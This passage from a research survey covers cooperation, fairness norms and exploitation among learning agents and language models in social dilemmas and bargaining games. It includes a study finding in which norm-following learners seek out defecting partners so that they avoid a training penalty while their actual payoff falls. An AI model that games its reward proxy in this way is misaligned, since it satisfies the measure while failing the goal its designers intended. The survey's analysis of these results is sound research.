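| Mixed | Half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

The norm-following learner (called deontological in the paper) and the kindness learner are rewarded for their moves, not for anyone's payoff, so they are prosocial only in a looser sense than the agents discussed so far.

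Every combination of learners played three games. The volunteer's dilemma is a form of Chicken, and the stag hunt here has a milder penalty for hunting alone than the stag hunt above.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 2 each |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 each | 2 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 1 each |
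| Stag hunt | 5 each | 1 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 2 each |

The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected long-run reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every move. The situation was the pair of moves from the previous round, so an agent could learn to answer defection with defection. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, during which the share of random moves fell gradually from 100% to zero. Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each pair and recorded how the agents were playing at the end of each run.

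| Partner of a selfish learner | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Both defect in every run | Both cooperate in 21% of runs | Both defect in 36% |
| Utilitarian, norm-following, kindness or mixed | Selfish learner exploits its partner in every run | Partner exploited in 56–57%, both cooperate in over 40% | Partner exploited in up to 43%, both cooperate in over 55% |
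| Equality | Both defect in every run | Both cooperate in 34% | Both cooperate in 45%, both defect in 42% |

Utilitarian, norm-following, kindness and mixed learners cooperated with each other in every run of every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner exploited all four every time, and only the equality learner defended itself.

The reward formulas explain most of this. When a selfish partner defects, the equality learner gets a reward of 0.4 if it cooperates, because the payoffs are 1 and 4, and a reward of 1 if it defects, because both get 2. Defecting also raises its own payoff from 1 to 2. But its reward is also 1 when both cooperate, so it has no reason to prefer 3 each to 2 each, and two equality learners paired together ended up defecting in half of their runs. The equality learner also exploited the four cooperative learners in 15–20% of runs, although its reward penalises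 that. Tennant and colleagues found that it hadn't finished learning, and with more rounds it slowly became fully cooperative with them.

Adding kindness to equality removed the protection against defectors. With equal weight on each, the mixed learner facing a defector gets 0.7 for cooperating (half of 0.4, plus 0.5) and 0.5 for defecting, so it cooperates. By the formula, the weight on equality would have to exceed 0.625 for defecting to give the higher reward. In the experiments, too, the mixed learner became more defensive only when nearly all of the weight was on equality.

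The norm-following learner cooperated with a defector in every run, but this must come from how the program breaks ties rather than from the learner's norm, which only forbids defecting against a cooperator. After a partner defects, both moves earn the learner 0, and its estimates for them also start at 0, so they stay tied. If the program broke ties at random, the learner would have defected against a defector about half the time without violating its norm.

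Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish learner should always defect in the volunteer's dilemma, for 5 points instead of 4, and always cooperate in the stag hunt, also for 5 instead of 4. In practice it cooperated about half the time and defected about half the time in both games. Defecting in the stag hunt hurt the learner as well as its partner, so it was hardly exploitation in the usual sense. The early, random rounds probably explain these results. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating and defecting are worth the same to a selfish agent in both games, so chance decides which one looks better when the exploration fades. The results for two selfish learners in the volunteer's dilemma fit this explanation, since both cooperated in 21% of runs and both defected in at most 25%, close to what two coin tosses would give. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting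 is better by a point against any partner, and the selfish learner defected every time. The percentages for the other two games probably reflect the training schedule more than the agents' objectives.

None of the four exploited learners learned to cooperate conditionally, even though they could see their partner's last move. The kindness learner earns its 5 points whatever its partner does. The utilitarian learner could raise the total in the long run if punishing a selfish partner taught that partner to cooperate, but Q-learning used this way is naive multi-agent RL, which ignores how an agent's actions affect what its partner learns. Piche and colleagues, who train language models in similar dilemmas, count an agent as robust only if it stops cooperating once its partner turns out to be uncooperative.

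### Choosing partners in a population

Cooperators might also protect themselves by avoiding defectors. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second network that chose its partner after seeing the last move of every other agent. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner 0. There were nine types of learner: a selfish type, four prosocial types (utilitarian, norm-following, equality and kindness), and an antisocial opposite of each prosocial type, such as one that minimises the total payoff. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each other type. Tennant and colleagues trained each population for 30,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs.

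Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated the most, on around 70% of moves. The selfish agents defected nearly all the time in most populations. Even with a utilitarian majority, they ended up cooperating in only about 10% of games, since the generous agents around them gave them little reason to change.

Selfish agents cooperated most, in nearly 40% of games, when most agents were equality learners. Tennant and colleagues connect this to the equality learners' own rate of cooperation, which was also about 40%. That can't be the whole explanation, because a selfish agent earns more by defecting against any partner that cooperates at a fixed rate, whatever the rate. It may matter that equality learners get the highest reward for making the same move as their partner. They see the partner's previous move, and if they copy it, they are playing tit for tat. A selfish agent that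 meets the same partners again then has a reason to cooperate. The drawback was that equality came as often from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

Partner choice made things worse for the norm-following learners. When they were the majority, they learned to seek out partners that always defect, especially the aggressive type and the type that minimises the total payoff. Their training reward penalised them only for defecting against a cooperator. Because a small share of all moves was random, even a norm-following agent with a fully cooperative policy sometimes defected by accident, and it lost 5 points if its partner had cooperated before. By repeatedly choosing known defectors, the agents avoided this penalty and kept their training reward high, but they received a payoff of 0 from the game. Norm-following agents earned the lowest payoffs of any type, and prosocial agents in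 general earned less than selfish and antisocial ones.

Selfish learners can become cooperative even when nobody in the population is prosocial. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies learners that adjust how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates and how often they do so after it defects. Pairs of these learners tend to end up defecting permanently. In a large population whose members learn at different speeds, they settle near generous tit for tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Their objectives are the same in both cases, so the reward alone would not predict this result either.

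### How much reward to share

Between a selfish agent and one trained on the sum there are many possible weightings, and games differ in how much concern for others they require. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure this with an arrangement they call reward exchange. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent $i$ ends up with

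$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

At $s = 1$ every agent is selfish, and at $s = 1/n$ they all maximise the total reward. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains the better choice for each of them, whatever the others do. If $s^*$ is high, agents need to share only a little to make cooperation the better choice.

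With two agents, $1-s$ equals Peysakhovich and Lerer's $\alpha$. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent does better by cooperating once $\alpha$ exceeds one quarter, so the game's self-interest level is 0.75. The stag hunt has no self-interest level, because Willis and colleagues require that cooperating always raises the total reward, and hunting stag alone lowers it.

In larger games $s^*$ cannot be calculated directly, so it is estimated by training. Training begins with one agent in the game, and others are added until the group is complete, with every agent keeping its whole reward. Then $s$ is lowered in steps, and training continues at each step. This makes the test demanding, because the agents have already learned to play selfishly and have to change how they play. The estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total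 at any $s$.

In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and stop regrowing once it is empty. Groups of two to four selfish agents managed the patches well. In groups of five or more, each agent bore so little of the damage from overpicking that they stripped the patches bare. Sharing rewards prevented this in groups of seven, and the improvement was abrupt, with the total harvest rising from 295 apples at $s = 0.33$ to 540 at $s = 0.29$. At $s = 0.29$, each agent still gives its own apples two and a half times the weight it gives to any other agent's.

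In the second game, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Willis and colleagues put its level between 0.25 and 0.29. The total at $s = 0.29$ was 4,173, compared with 4,613 at 0.25, and with five training runs the difference had a p-value of 0.06. That met their cut-off of 0.1, but the more usual 0.05 would have moved the estimate up a step. A third game, in which agents pick mushrooms that benefit either themselves or the group, turned out not to be a dilemma, because the mushrooms that help everyone were also the best choice for a selfish agent in the long run. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total.

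After training with reward exchange in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on whether rewards are actually transferred. Willis and colleagues describe the exchange as a contract under which agents hand over part of their rewards. Under that contract, if the other six agents each picked the same number of apples, the cleaner would receive about 86% as much as each of them at $s = 0.25$. But if a designer used the same formula only as a training objective, without transferring rewards, the cleaner would learn the same behaviour but receive a payoff of 0.

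The method also gives every agent the same $s$, so it doesn't measure what happens when only some of them share. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues mixed the trained cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and found that an agent always collected more apples by using the selfish policy, however many of the others cooperated. This suggests that a single agent trained to share, in a group that doesn't, would be in much the same position as the prosocial agent in the prisoner's dilemma.

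## Cooperative agents with different ideas of fairness

Two agents that care about each other's payoffs can still fail to agree, because there is more than one way to combine two payoffs into a single reward. Stastny and colleagues show this with a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Agent 2 chooses Bach | Agent 2 chooses Stravinsky |
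|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Agent 1 learned to maximize the sum of the payoffs, so it chooses Bach, where the sum is 5 instead of 4. Agent 2 learned to maximize the smaller payoff, so it chooses Stravinsky, where the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. If they first meet after training, both get 0, although neither is selfish.

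The agents can fail to agree even when each holds out for the concert its partner prefers. In this example each happens to hold out for its own favourite, which may look selfish, but suppose they swap objectives. Agent 1 now chooses Stravinsky, which is worth 2 points less to it than Bach, and Agent 2 chooses Bach, which is worth 1 point less to it than Stravinsky. They still get 0.

### Three welfare functions

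Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the agents' average payoffs, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their payoffs if they fail to agree, which are both 0 here. If the agents play many rounds, they can also divide their time between the two concerts.

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Best plan in this game | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $V_1 + V_2$ | Always Bach | 4 and 1 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of $V_1 - d_1$ and $V_2 - d_2$, among Pareto-optimal outcomes | Always Stravinsky | 2 and 2 |
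| Nash | $(V_1 - d_1)(V_2 - d_2)$ | Bach half the time | 3 and 1.5 |

To get the last row, let $b$ be the share of rounds in which they go to Bach. Agent 1 averages $2 + 2b$ and Agent 2 averages $2 - b$, so the product is

$$(2+2b)(2-b) = 4 + 2b - 2b^2$$

which peaks at 4.5 when $b$ is one half. A coin that both agents can see would do equally well.

The names vary between authors. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) call the smallest payoff the Rawlsian measure, after the philosopher John Rawls, and use "egalitarian" for the least inequality. An agent that cared only about inequality would value payoffs of 1 each and 2 each equally, but the egalitarian function in the table ranks 2 each higher.

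All three functions are impartial, meaning that swapping the two agents' payoffs doesn't change the score. This rules out some demands. No impartial function favours payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10), because (1, 11) scores the same as (11, 1), and both agents prefer (15, 10) to (11, 1). In a symmetric game, where the matched outcomes pay (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them with a fair coin is optimal under every impartial function, so serious disagreement can arise only in an asymmetric game.

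Whether a game is asymmetric can depend on the units, though. If we halve Agent 1's payoffs, the two concerts pay 2, 1 and 1, 2, and the game is symmetric. Both concerts now score the same on the utilitarian function, and equal time at each scores highest on the egalitarian function, as it already did on the Nash function. The original disagreement between the functions therefore depends on treating a point for one agent as comparable with a point for the other. The Nash product doesn't require this comparison, because rescaling one agent's payoffs never changes which outcome has the largest product.

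### Two ways to train a cooperator

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first is LOLA, Foerster's opponent-shaping method. A LOLA agent maximises the payoff it would get after its partner's next learning step. Its update is

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

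where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The first term after $\theta_1$ is the naive update. The second combines how Agent 1's behaviour changes what its partner learns with how much that change is worth to Agent 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learn tit for tat, while two naive learners usually end up defecting.

LOLA agents are selfish in the sense used here, since each maximises its own payoff. They cooperate because doing so raises that payoff once they account for how their partner learns. In a single round of Bach or Stravinsky, the term that accounts for the partner's learning pushes Agent 1 further towards Bach whenever it already chooses Bach more than a third of the time, because a partner that learns from this will follow. It likewise pushes Agent 2 towards Stravinsky whenever Agent 2 chooses Stravinsky more than a third of the time. The term that produces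 cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma therefore makes both agents more insistent in a bargaining problem.

The second method builds on approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a 2017 algorithm by Lerer and Peysakhovich. The designer picks a welfare function, then trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise it and another policy to punish. During play, the agent compares its partner's moves with those the cooperative policy would have made. If the partner gains too much by deviating, the agent punishes it for a calculated number of steps and then cooperates again. The original algorithm used only the sum of payoffs as its welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also used an inequity-averse function, which subtracts from that sum a penalty of $\beta$ times the gap between the agents' running totals. If the penalty applied to each round separately, Bach would be worth $5 - 3\beta$ and Stravinsky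 4, so the agent would prefer Stravinsky once $\beta$ exceeded one third.

### Four games and one score

The researchers used two games with one obvious way to cooperate and two asymmetric bargaining problems.

| Game | Rules | Can an agent gain by defecting? | Competing fair outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect in each round | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was its colour | Yes | No |
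| Repeated Bach or Stravinsky | The game above, played many times | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Both players must step on a Cooperation coin together, while only the player of its colour can take a Disagreement coin | Yes | Yes |

In the last game, always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. A fairer plan lets the other player take a Disagreement coin now and then without punishment.

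Success is hard to compare across these games, since any single measure would take sides in the dispute. Stastny and colleagues therefore score each pair by whichever welfare function is kindest to it:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \max_{w}\; \frac{w(\pi) - w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'} w(\pi') - w(\pi^d)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the pair's behaviour and $\pi^d$ is failure to cooperate. If the two functions are the sum of the payoffs and the smaller payoff, a pair that always goes to Bach or always goes to Stravinsky scores 1. A mismatch scores 0, and two agents choosing at random score 0.45. The score measures whether a pair has found a defensible agreement, regardless of who benefits from it.

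### Strangers with the same norm and with different ones

Agents that had trained together cooperated well in all four games. Agents from separate runs also usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game. In the two bargaining problems, pairing agents from separate runs lowered the score slightly when both had the same welfare function and severely when they had different ones.

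Different norms did not always harm tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. Two strangers that both used the sum scored 0.82, and two that both used the inequity-averse function scored 0.95. With one of each, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which function.

The game's rules may explain the difference, though Stastny and colleagues don't offer an explanation. If the player that gains less from Cooperation coins cares about inequality, it will sometimes take a Disagreement coin to catch up. Its partner, which cares only about the players' total gain, treats this as defection and punishes it. In the opposite arrangement, the player that gains less cares only about the total, so it doesn't try to catch up and its partner has nothing to punish. The researchers did observe agents punishing moves that followed a different but impartial norm.

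The LOLA results are clearest in Bach or Stravinsky, where separate pairs settled on different concerts and agents that had not trained together often failed to choose the same one. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA pairs learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. The researchers labelled agents from the pairs slightly nearer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", and these agents did only a little worse with the other agents than with fellow utilitarian ones.

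They also discarded the Bach or Stravinsky runs in which tit-for-tat agents trained on the sum learned to go to Stravinsky. Leaving these runs out probably makes cross-play under a shared welfare function look more reliable than it is.

### Why training together hides the disagreement

The learning rule from hold-or-concede could explain the discarded runs. For a pair trained on the sum of their rewards, a match on Bach gives 5, a match on Stravinsky 4 and a mismatch 0. Each agent does better with Bach only if its partner chooses Bach more than four ninths of the time, or about 44%. A pair that starts out choosing Bach 50% of the time therefore ends up always choosing Bach, while a pair that starts at 40% ends up always choosing Stravinsky. The second pair stays there because the total would fall from 4 to 0 if only one agent switched. An agent from the first pair gets 0 with an agent from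 the second because they choose differently, even though both pairs were trained on the same reward.

For a pair trained on the smaller payoff, the threshold is two thirds, so the pair learns Stravinsky if it starts at 50%. If one agent is instead trained on the sum and the other on the smaller payoff, again from 50% and with a step size of 0.1, the first shifts slightly towards Bach at first and the second towards Stravinsky. But a mismatch is worth nothing to either, and after eight updates both always choose Stravinsky.

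All of these pairs agree in every round by the end of training. Because the agents train together, one can give way early, so a developer could not tell from the training scores that they disagree about fairness. The disagreement matters only when each agent has already adapted to a different partner, as when two companies train their negotiators separately.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes how conventions shared only by training partners also cause problems in purely cooperative games. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) is a recent attempt to avoid such conventions by letting agents read each other's attention. Not every task produces them. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate training runs did almost as well with each other as with their own partners, perhaps because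 driving depends less on convention than choosing between two concerts does.

A convention problem is easier to fix if the agents want the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents have identical preferences over outcomes, from conflict, where their objectives differ. Two agents trained to maximize the sum of payoffs have miscoordinated if they learned to choose different concerts, and both would welcome the message "Bach". If one was instead trained to maximize the smaller payoff, their objectives differ and the message wouldn't resolve the problem. By this definition, two impartial agents can be in conflict.

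### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues address this problem by giving an agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function and draws again from the set if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as defection.

Suppose both agents accept both concerts and pick again at random after each mismatch. They have an even chance of matching in every round, so they lose one round on average before they agree. The average is the same if only one of them is flexible. Stastny and colleagues found that in Bach or Stravinsky, agents failed to coordinate only when no welfare function was acceptable to both.

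The table gives cross-play scores in the asymmetric Coin Game, with one player's set in the rows and the other's in the columns.

| | Sum only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For the pair that scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raises the score to 0.91 or 0.69, depending on which agent it is. Stastny and colleagues argue that adding a second function to an agent's set leaves neither side worse off, but the scores don't clearly show this. When both players use only the sum, making one flexible lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.69, though making the other flexible raises it to 0.85. An agent can presumably lose time by trying a norm its partner doesn't share.

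Flexibility can also cause deadlock. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) tested agents in games where both players always receive the same reward. Flexible agents are usually trained with many partners that each follow one fixed convention, so they learn to wait and follow. In a simulated manufacturing task with five equally good ways to build an object, one such agent scored 74.1 out of 100 with fixed partners but only 7.7 with partners that could adapt, because each player kept making non-committal moves while waiting for the other to commit. Another existing method still scored 82.7 with adaptive partners. Stastny and colleagues' agents avoid this deadlock because they always act on some norm and redraw at random.

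Sriraman and colleagues train their agent with both fixed partners and partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others. It learns to try for a better convention before giving in. In the matrix game, it held out for three to six rounds against a partner fixed on the worst convention, while most other agents gave in after one to three. When conventions differed in value, this strategy lowered its reward by up to 5% with fixed partners and raised it by 10–50% with adaptive ones. But a "better" convention is well defined in these games only because the players share a reward. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that steers flexible partners towards its preferred concert is imposing its own norm on them.

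### The flexible agent serves the other's norm

If a flexible agent meets one that accepts only the inequity-averse function, the pair ends up following the inequity-averse function. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. The stakes are clearest from the viewpoint of the people who deploy the agents. Suppose each owner can deploy either an agent fixed on its favourite concert or a flexible one. Leaving out the rounds lost before they settle, the average payoffs are:

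| | Agent 2 fixed on Stravinsky | Agent 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 fixed on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Agent 1 flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Norm-switching recreates the hold-or-concede problem. An agent does best by being flexible when its partner is fixed and fixed when its partner is flexible, so agents that disagree about fairness end up competing over which of them has to be flexible.

A flexible agent can also hold out more subtly, by redrawing its favourite norm more often than the others. If Agent 1 picks Bach 90% of the time and Agent 2 redraws evenly, they still lose only one round on average before they match, but Agent 1's payoff after that rises from 3 to 3.8 and Agent 2's falls from 1.5 to 1.1. If Agent 2 responds by picking Stravinsky 90% of the time, they lose an average of about four and a half rounds before they match. Stastny and colleagues' episodes of this game lasted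 20 rounds.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that better algorithms can't remove the trade-off. Suppose each norm is an equilibrium when both agents follow it, but Agent 1 follows one norm and Agent 2 follows another. Agent 1 then gets no more than it would by adopting Agent 2's norm, because that norm prescribes a best reply to Agent 2's behavior. The same holds for Agent 2. (They state a tighter limit, the worse of the two norms for each agent, but the equilibrium condition supports only the limit given here.) A policy that reaches good outcomes with every partner therefore has to adapt to its partner, and the partner's best reply to such a policy is to insist on its own norm.

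The worst case is two agents that each punish forever after the first deviation. Each treats the other's norm as a deviation, so both end up punishing. In Bach or Stravinsky, Agent 2 punishes Agent 1 most harshly by always choosing Stravinsky, which limits Agent 1 to 2 points. Agent 1 punishes Agent 2 most harshly by always choosing Bach. These are the same choices the agents would make if they were holding out for their preferred option. Because the choices never match, both agents get 0 for the rest of the game.

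An experiment in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) fits the trade-off. Some agents played a version of Bach or Stravinsky without changing their behaviour when they earned nothing. They got their preferred equilibrium against every learning agent, because only the learners adapted.

### Language models that discuss the principle

Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about which principle to use. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, tried something close to this with the language model Qwen3-14B. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants to minimise costs and one that wants the highest quality. Qwen3-14B played one persona and a frozen copy of it played the other. A separate judge model scored the solution from 0 to 5 for how well it served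 a broad goal called Collective Agency, which includes supporting other people's ability to act. If the two failed to agree within seven turns, the reward was 0.

During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%. A judge model preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in 63% of comparisons. A version trained on the same goal without negotiating won only 42% of its comparisons with the original, so learning a cooperative value alone didn't teach it to resolve conflicts.

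But the personas were only prompts given to the same model, and the reward didn't depend on which persona won. Stastny and colleagues' agents also agreed in this setting. Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't pair their model with one trained separately, and they warn that faster agreement may just be premature compromise.

Chaki and colleagues had two language models, which they didn't train, debate for three rounds over how to divide scarce hospital resources, such as three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. One model had documents setting out an ethical framework, such as a utilitarian or Rawlsian one. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The final allocation sometimes met fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal had met. Only one agent had a framework, so the study doesn't test what happens when two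 impartial norms conflict. The agents with a framework also didn't consistently optimise it, so two language models with conflicting instructions might disagree less than their instructions imply.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), different language models played a concert game against each other. Among the larger models, which side got its preferred concert depended more on position in the game than on which model was playing. The favoured concert was also listed first, so the models may just have tended to choose the first label. Pairs that included a smaller model with 8 billion parameters did not take turns as the larger models did.

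Sharing a norm doesn't guarantee a good deal either. In the resource-buying game from Yao and colleagues, both models asked for the same quantity of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. In nearly half of those rounds, an unequal split would have earned them more together because their projects needed different amounts.

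## Language models trained for themselves or for the pair

Most of the language-model studies above used prompts to set each model's goal. Piche and colleagues instead trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding some for their own points and others for the pair's total, and then had them play each other. They also used opponent shaping to train agents that cooperate only while their partner does.

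### Ten coins and a private hand

Piche and colleagues used three games of ten rounds each. The first is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompts call the moves A and B and never name the game, to keep models from recalling the textbook answer.

The second game, Split No-Comm, is the text version of the item-division game without refusals. Both agents know all the values and bid at the same time. Here they divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and each agent values all items of a given kind at either 1 or 10 points each.

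Trust-and-Split has only ten coins to divide, but it adds private information and talk. In each round, each agent receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one free-form message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests add up to ten or fewer, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. In either case, the hands and requests are then revealed, so each agent can see whether the other lied before the next round.

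If both agents are honest and leave the coins to whoever values them more, the winner of the hand gets 100 points and the other gets none. Each wins half the time, so they average 50. If both always ask for ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so they average 27.5. But in any single round, asking for ten is the best request whatever the partner asks for, as defecting is in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Over ten rounds, an agent can make generosity worthwhile for its partner by being less generous after a greedy request.

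### Own points or the pair's total

The training method is a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt at a task with other attempts at the same task. Piche and colleagues have the model play the same game $K$ times with the same random events, such as the hands. The credit for a move in round $t$ of game $k$, called its advantage, is

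$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_t^{(m)}$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of points from round $t$ onwards, with later points counting slightly less. Since luck is the same in all $K$ games, a positive advantage reflects what the agents did and not the hands they held. Training then makes every word of that move more likely.

One model plays both sides. Multi-agent GRPO, a form of naive multi-agent RL, has a selfish and a prosocial version. The selfish version credits each side's moves with only that side's points, while the prosocial version credits them with the sum of both sides' points.

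Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, rewarding each model for its own points, and all of them became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the greedy score and then drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

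The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, over eight training runs.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Summed-reward and summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Greedy and summed-reward | 50.6 | 17.5 | 68.1 |

The summed-reward agent gets 17.5 points with a greedy partner, 10 fewer than a greedy agent would get in its place. The greedy partner gets 50.6, barely more than the 49.9 that each agent gets when both are trained on summed rewards, so it gains almost none of what the summed-reward agent loses. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* had reported the same pattern with small networks, where agents trained on summed rewards kept cooperating with selfish agents that exploited them.

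However, each of these two agents had trained only against its own kind before Piche and colleagues paired them. This is equivalent to matching an SS agent with a PP agent in the contract game. The pairing doesn't show what a summed-reward agent would learn if its partner were greedy from the start.

The summed-reward agent's objective seems to explain only 2.5 of the 10 points that separate it from a greedy agent in its place. Suppose its greedy partner is honest about its hand and always asks for ten coins. When the summed-reward agent has the winning hand, each coin it gets adds 10 points to the total instead of 1, so it should ask for all ten. It would get five, worth 50 points. With the losing hand it should ask for none, so it would average 25 points to its partner's 52.5. A greedy agent in its place would also ask for ten with the losing hand and get five coins worth 1 point each,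 which would raise the average to 27.5. The other 7.5 points of the gap probably come from the summed-reward agent's lack of practice with greedy partners. Its actual scores imply that it got only about 3.4 coins when it had the winning hand, so it was giving away coins that it should have claimed to maximize the total.

On a larger scale, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies that shared one reward. In separate tests of collective action, the model's cooperation did not improve uniformly during training and depended on the incentives and enforcement in each situation.

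### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

LOLA, the opponent-shaping method that Stastny and colleagues used, is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* that requires less computation. It assumes that the partner chooses actions more often when they are worth more to it in the long run.

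The derivation starts from the agent's own payoff. Suppose the partner did something in an earlier round that turned out well for the agent. The agent would like the partner to do it more often, and the partner will if it leads to higher payoffs for the partner later. The agent can bring this about by becoming more likely to benefit the partner in the rounds that follow. If the partner's action turned out badly for the agent, the same reasoning tells it to make the following rounds worse for the partner. The credit for the agent's move in round $t$ becomes

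$$C_t = A_t^{\text{own}} + \beta\gamma\, A_t^{\text{partner}} \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^{\text{own}}$$

The first term is the ordinary advantage. The sum at the end measures how much better or worse than usual the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting more because $\gamma$ is below 1. This sum multiplies $A_t^{\text{partner}}$, which measures how good the current round's actions are for the partner. The coefficient $\beta$ scales this product, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary GRPO.

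For example, let $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal 1, and suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, while a greedy move has an advantage of +1 for the agent and −2 for its partner.

| Agent's move | Credit if earlier rounds went well (sum of +3) | Credit if they went badly (sum of −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | −1 + 6 = 5 | −1 − 6 = −7 |
| Greedy | 1 − 6 = −5 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

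Ordinary training would give the generous move −1 and the greedy move +1 in both columns, so the agent would learn to be greedy whatever happened in earlier rounds. With the extra term, it learns to be generous after good rounds and greedy after bad ones. Small networks trained this way on the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned something close to tit for tat.

Like LOLA agents, these agents are still selfish, even though calculating the extra term requires access to the partner's rewards. The agents need that access only during training, but two competing companies would be unlikely to give it to each other.

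*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* proves that the extra term also vanishes when both agents are already playing an equilibrium. Mutual greed is an equilibrium, so the method can steer training away from it but can't move two agents out of it once they have reached it.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for more than two agents, with one such term for each partner. All the terms use the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. If one partner is greedy and the others are generous, the formula doesn't directly identify which partner caused the loss.

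### Scores against cooperators and greedy agents

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents averaged 2.96 points out of a possible 3 when playing each other. The table gives their scores in the other two games, with the agent's points first and its partner's second. The cooperators and greedy agents in Split No-Comm follow fixed rules, while those in Trust-and-Split are the trained agents described above.

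| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

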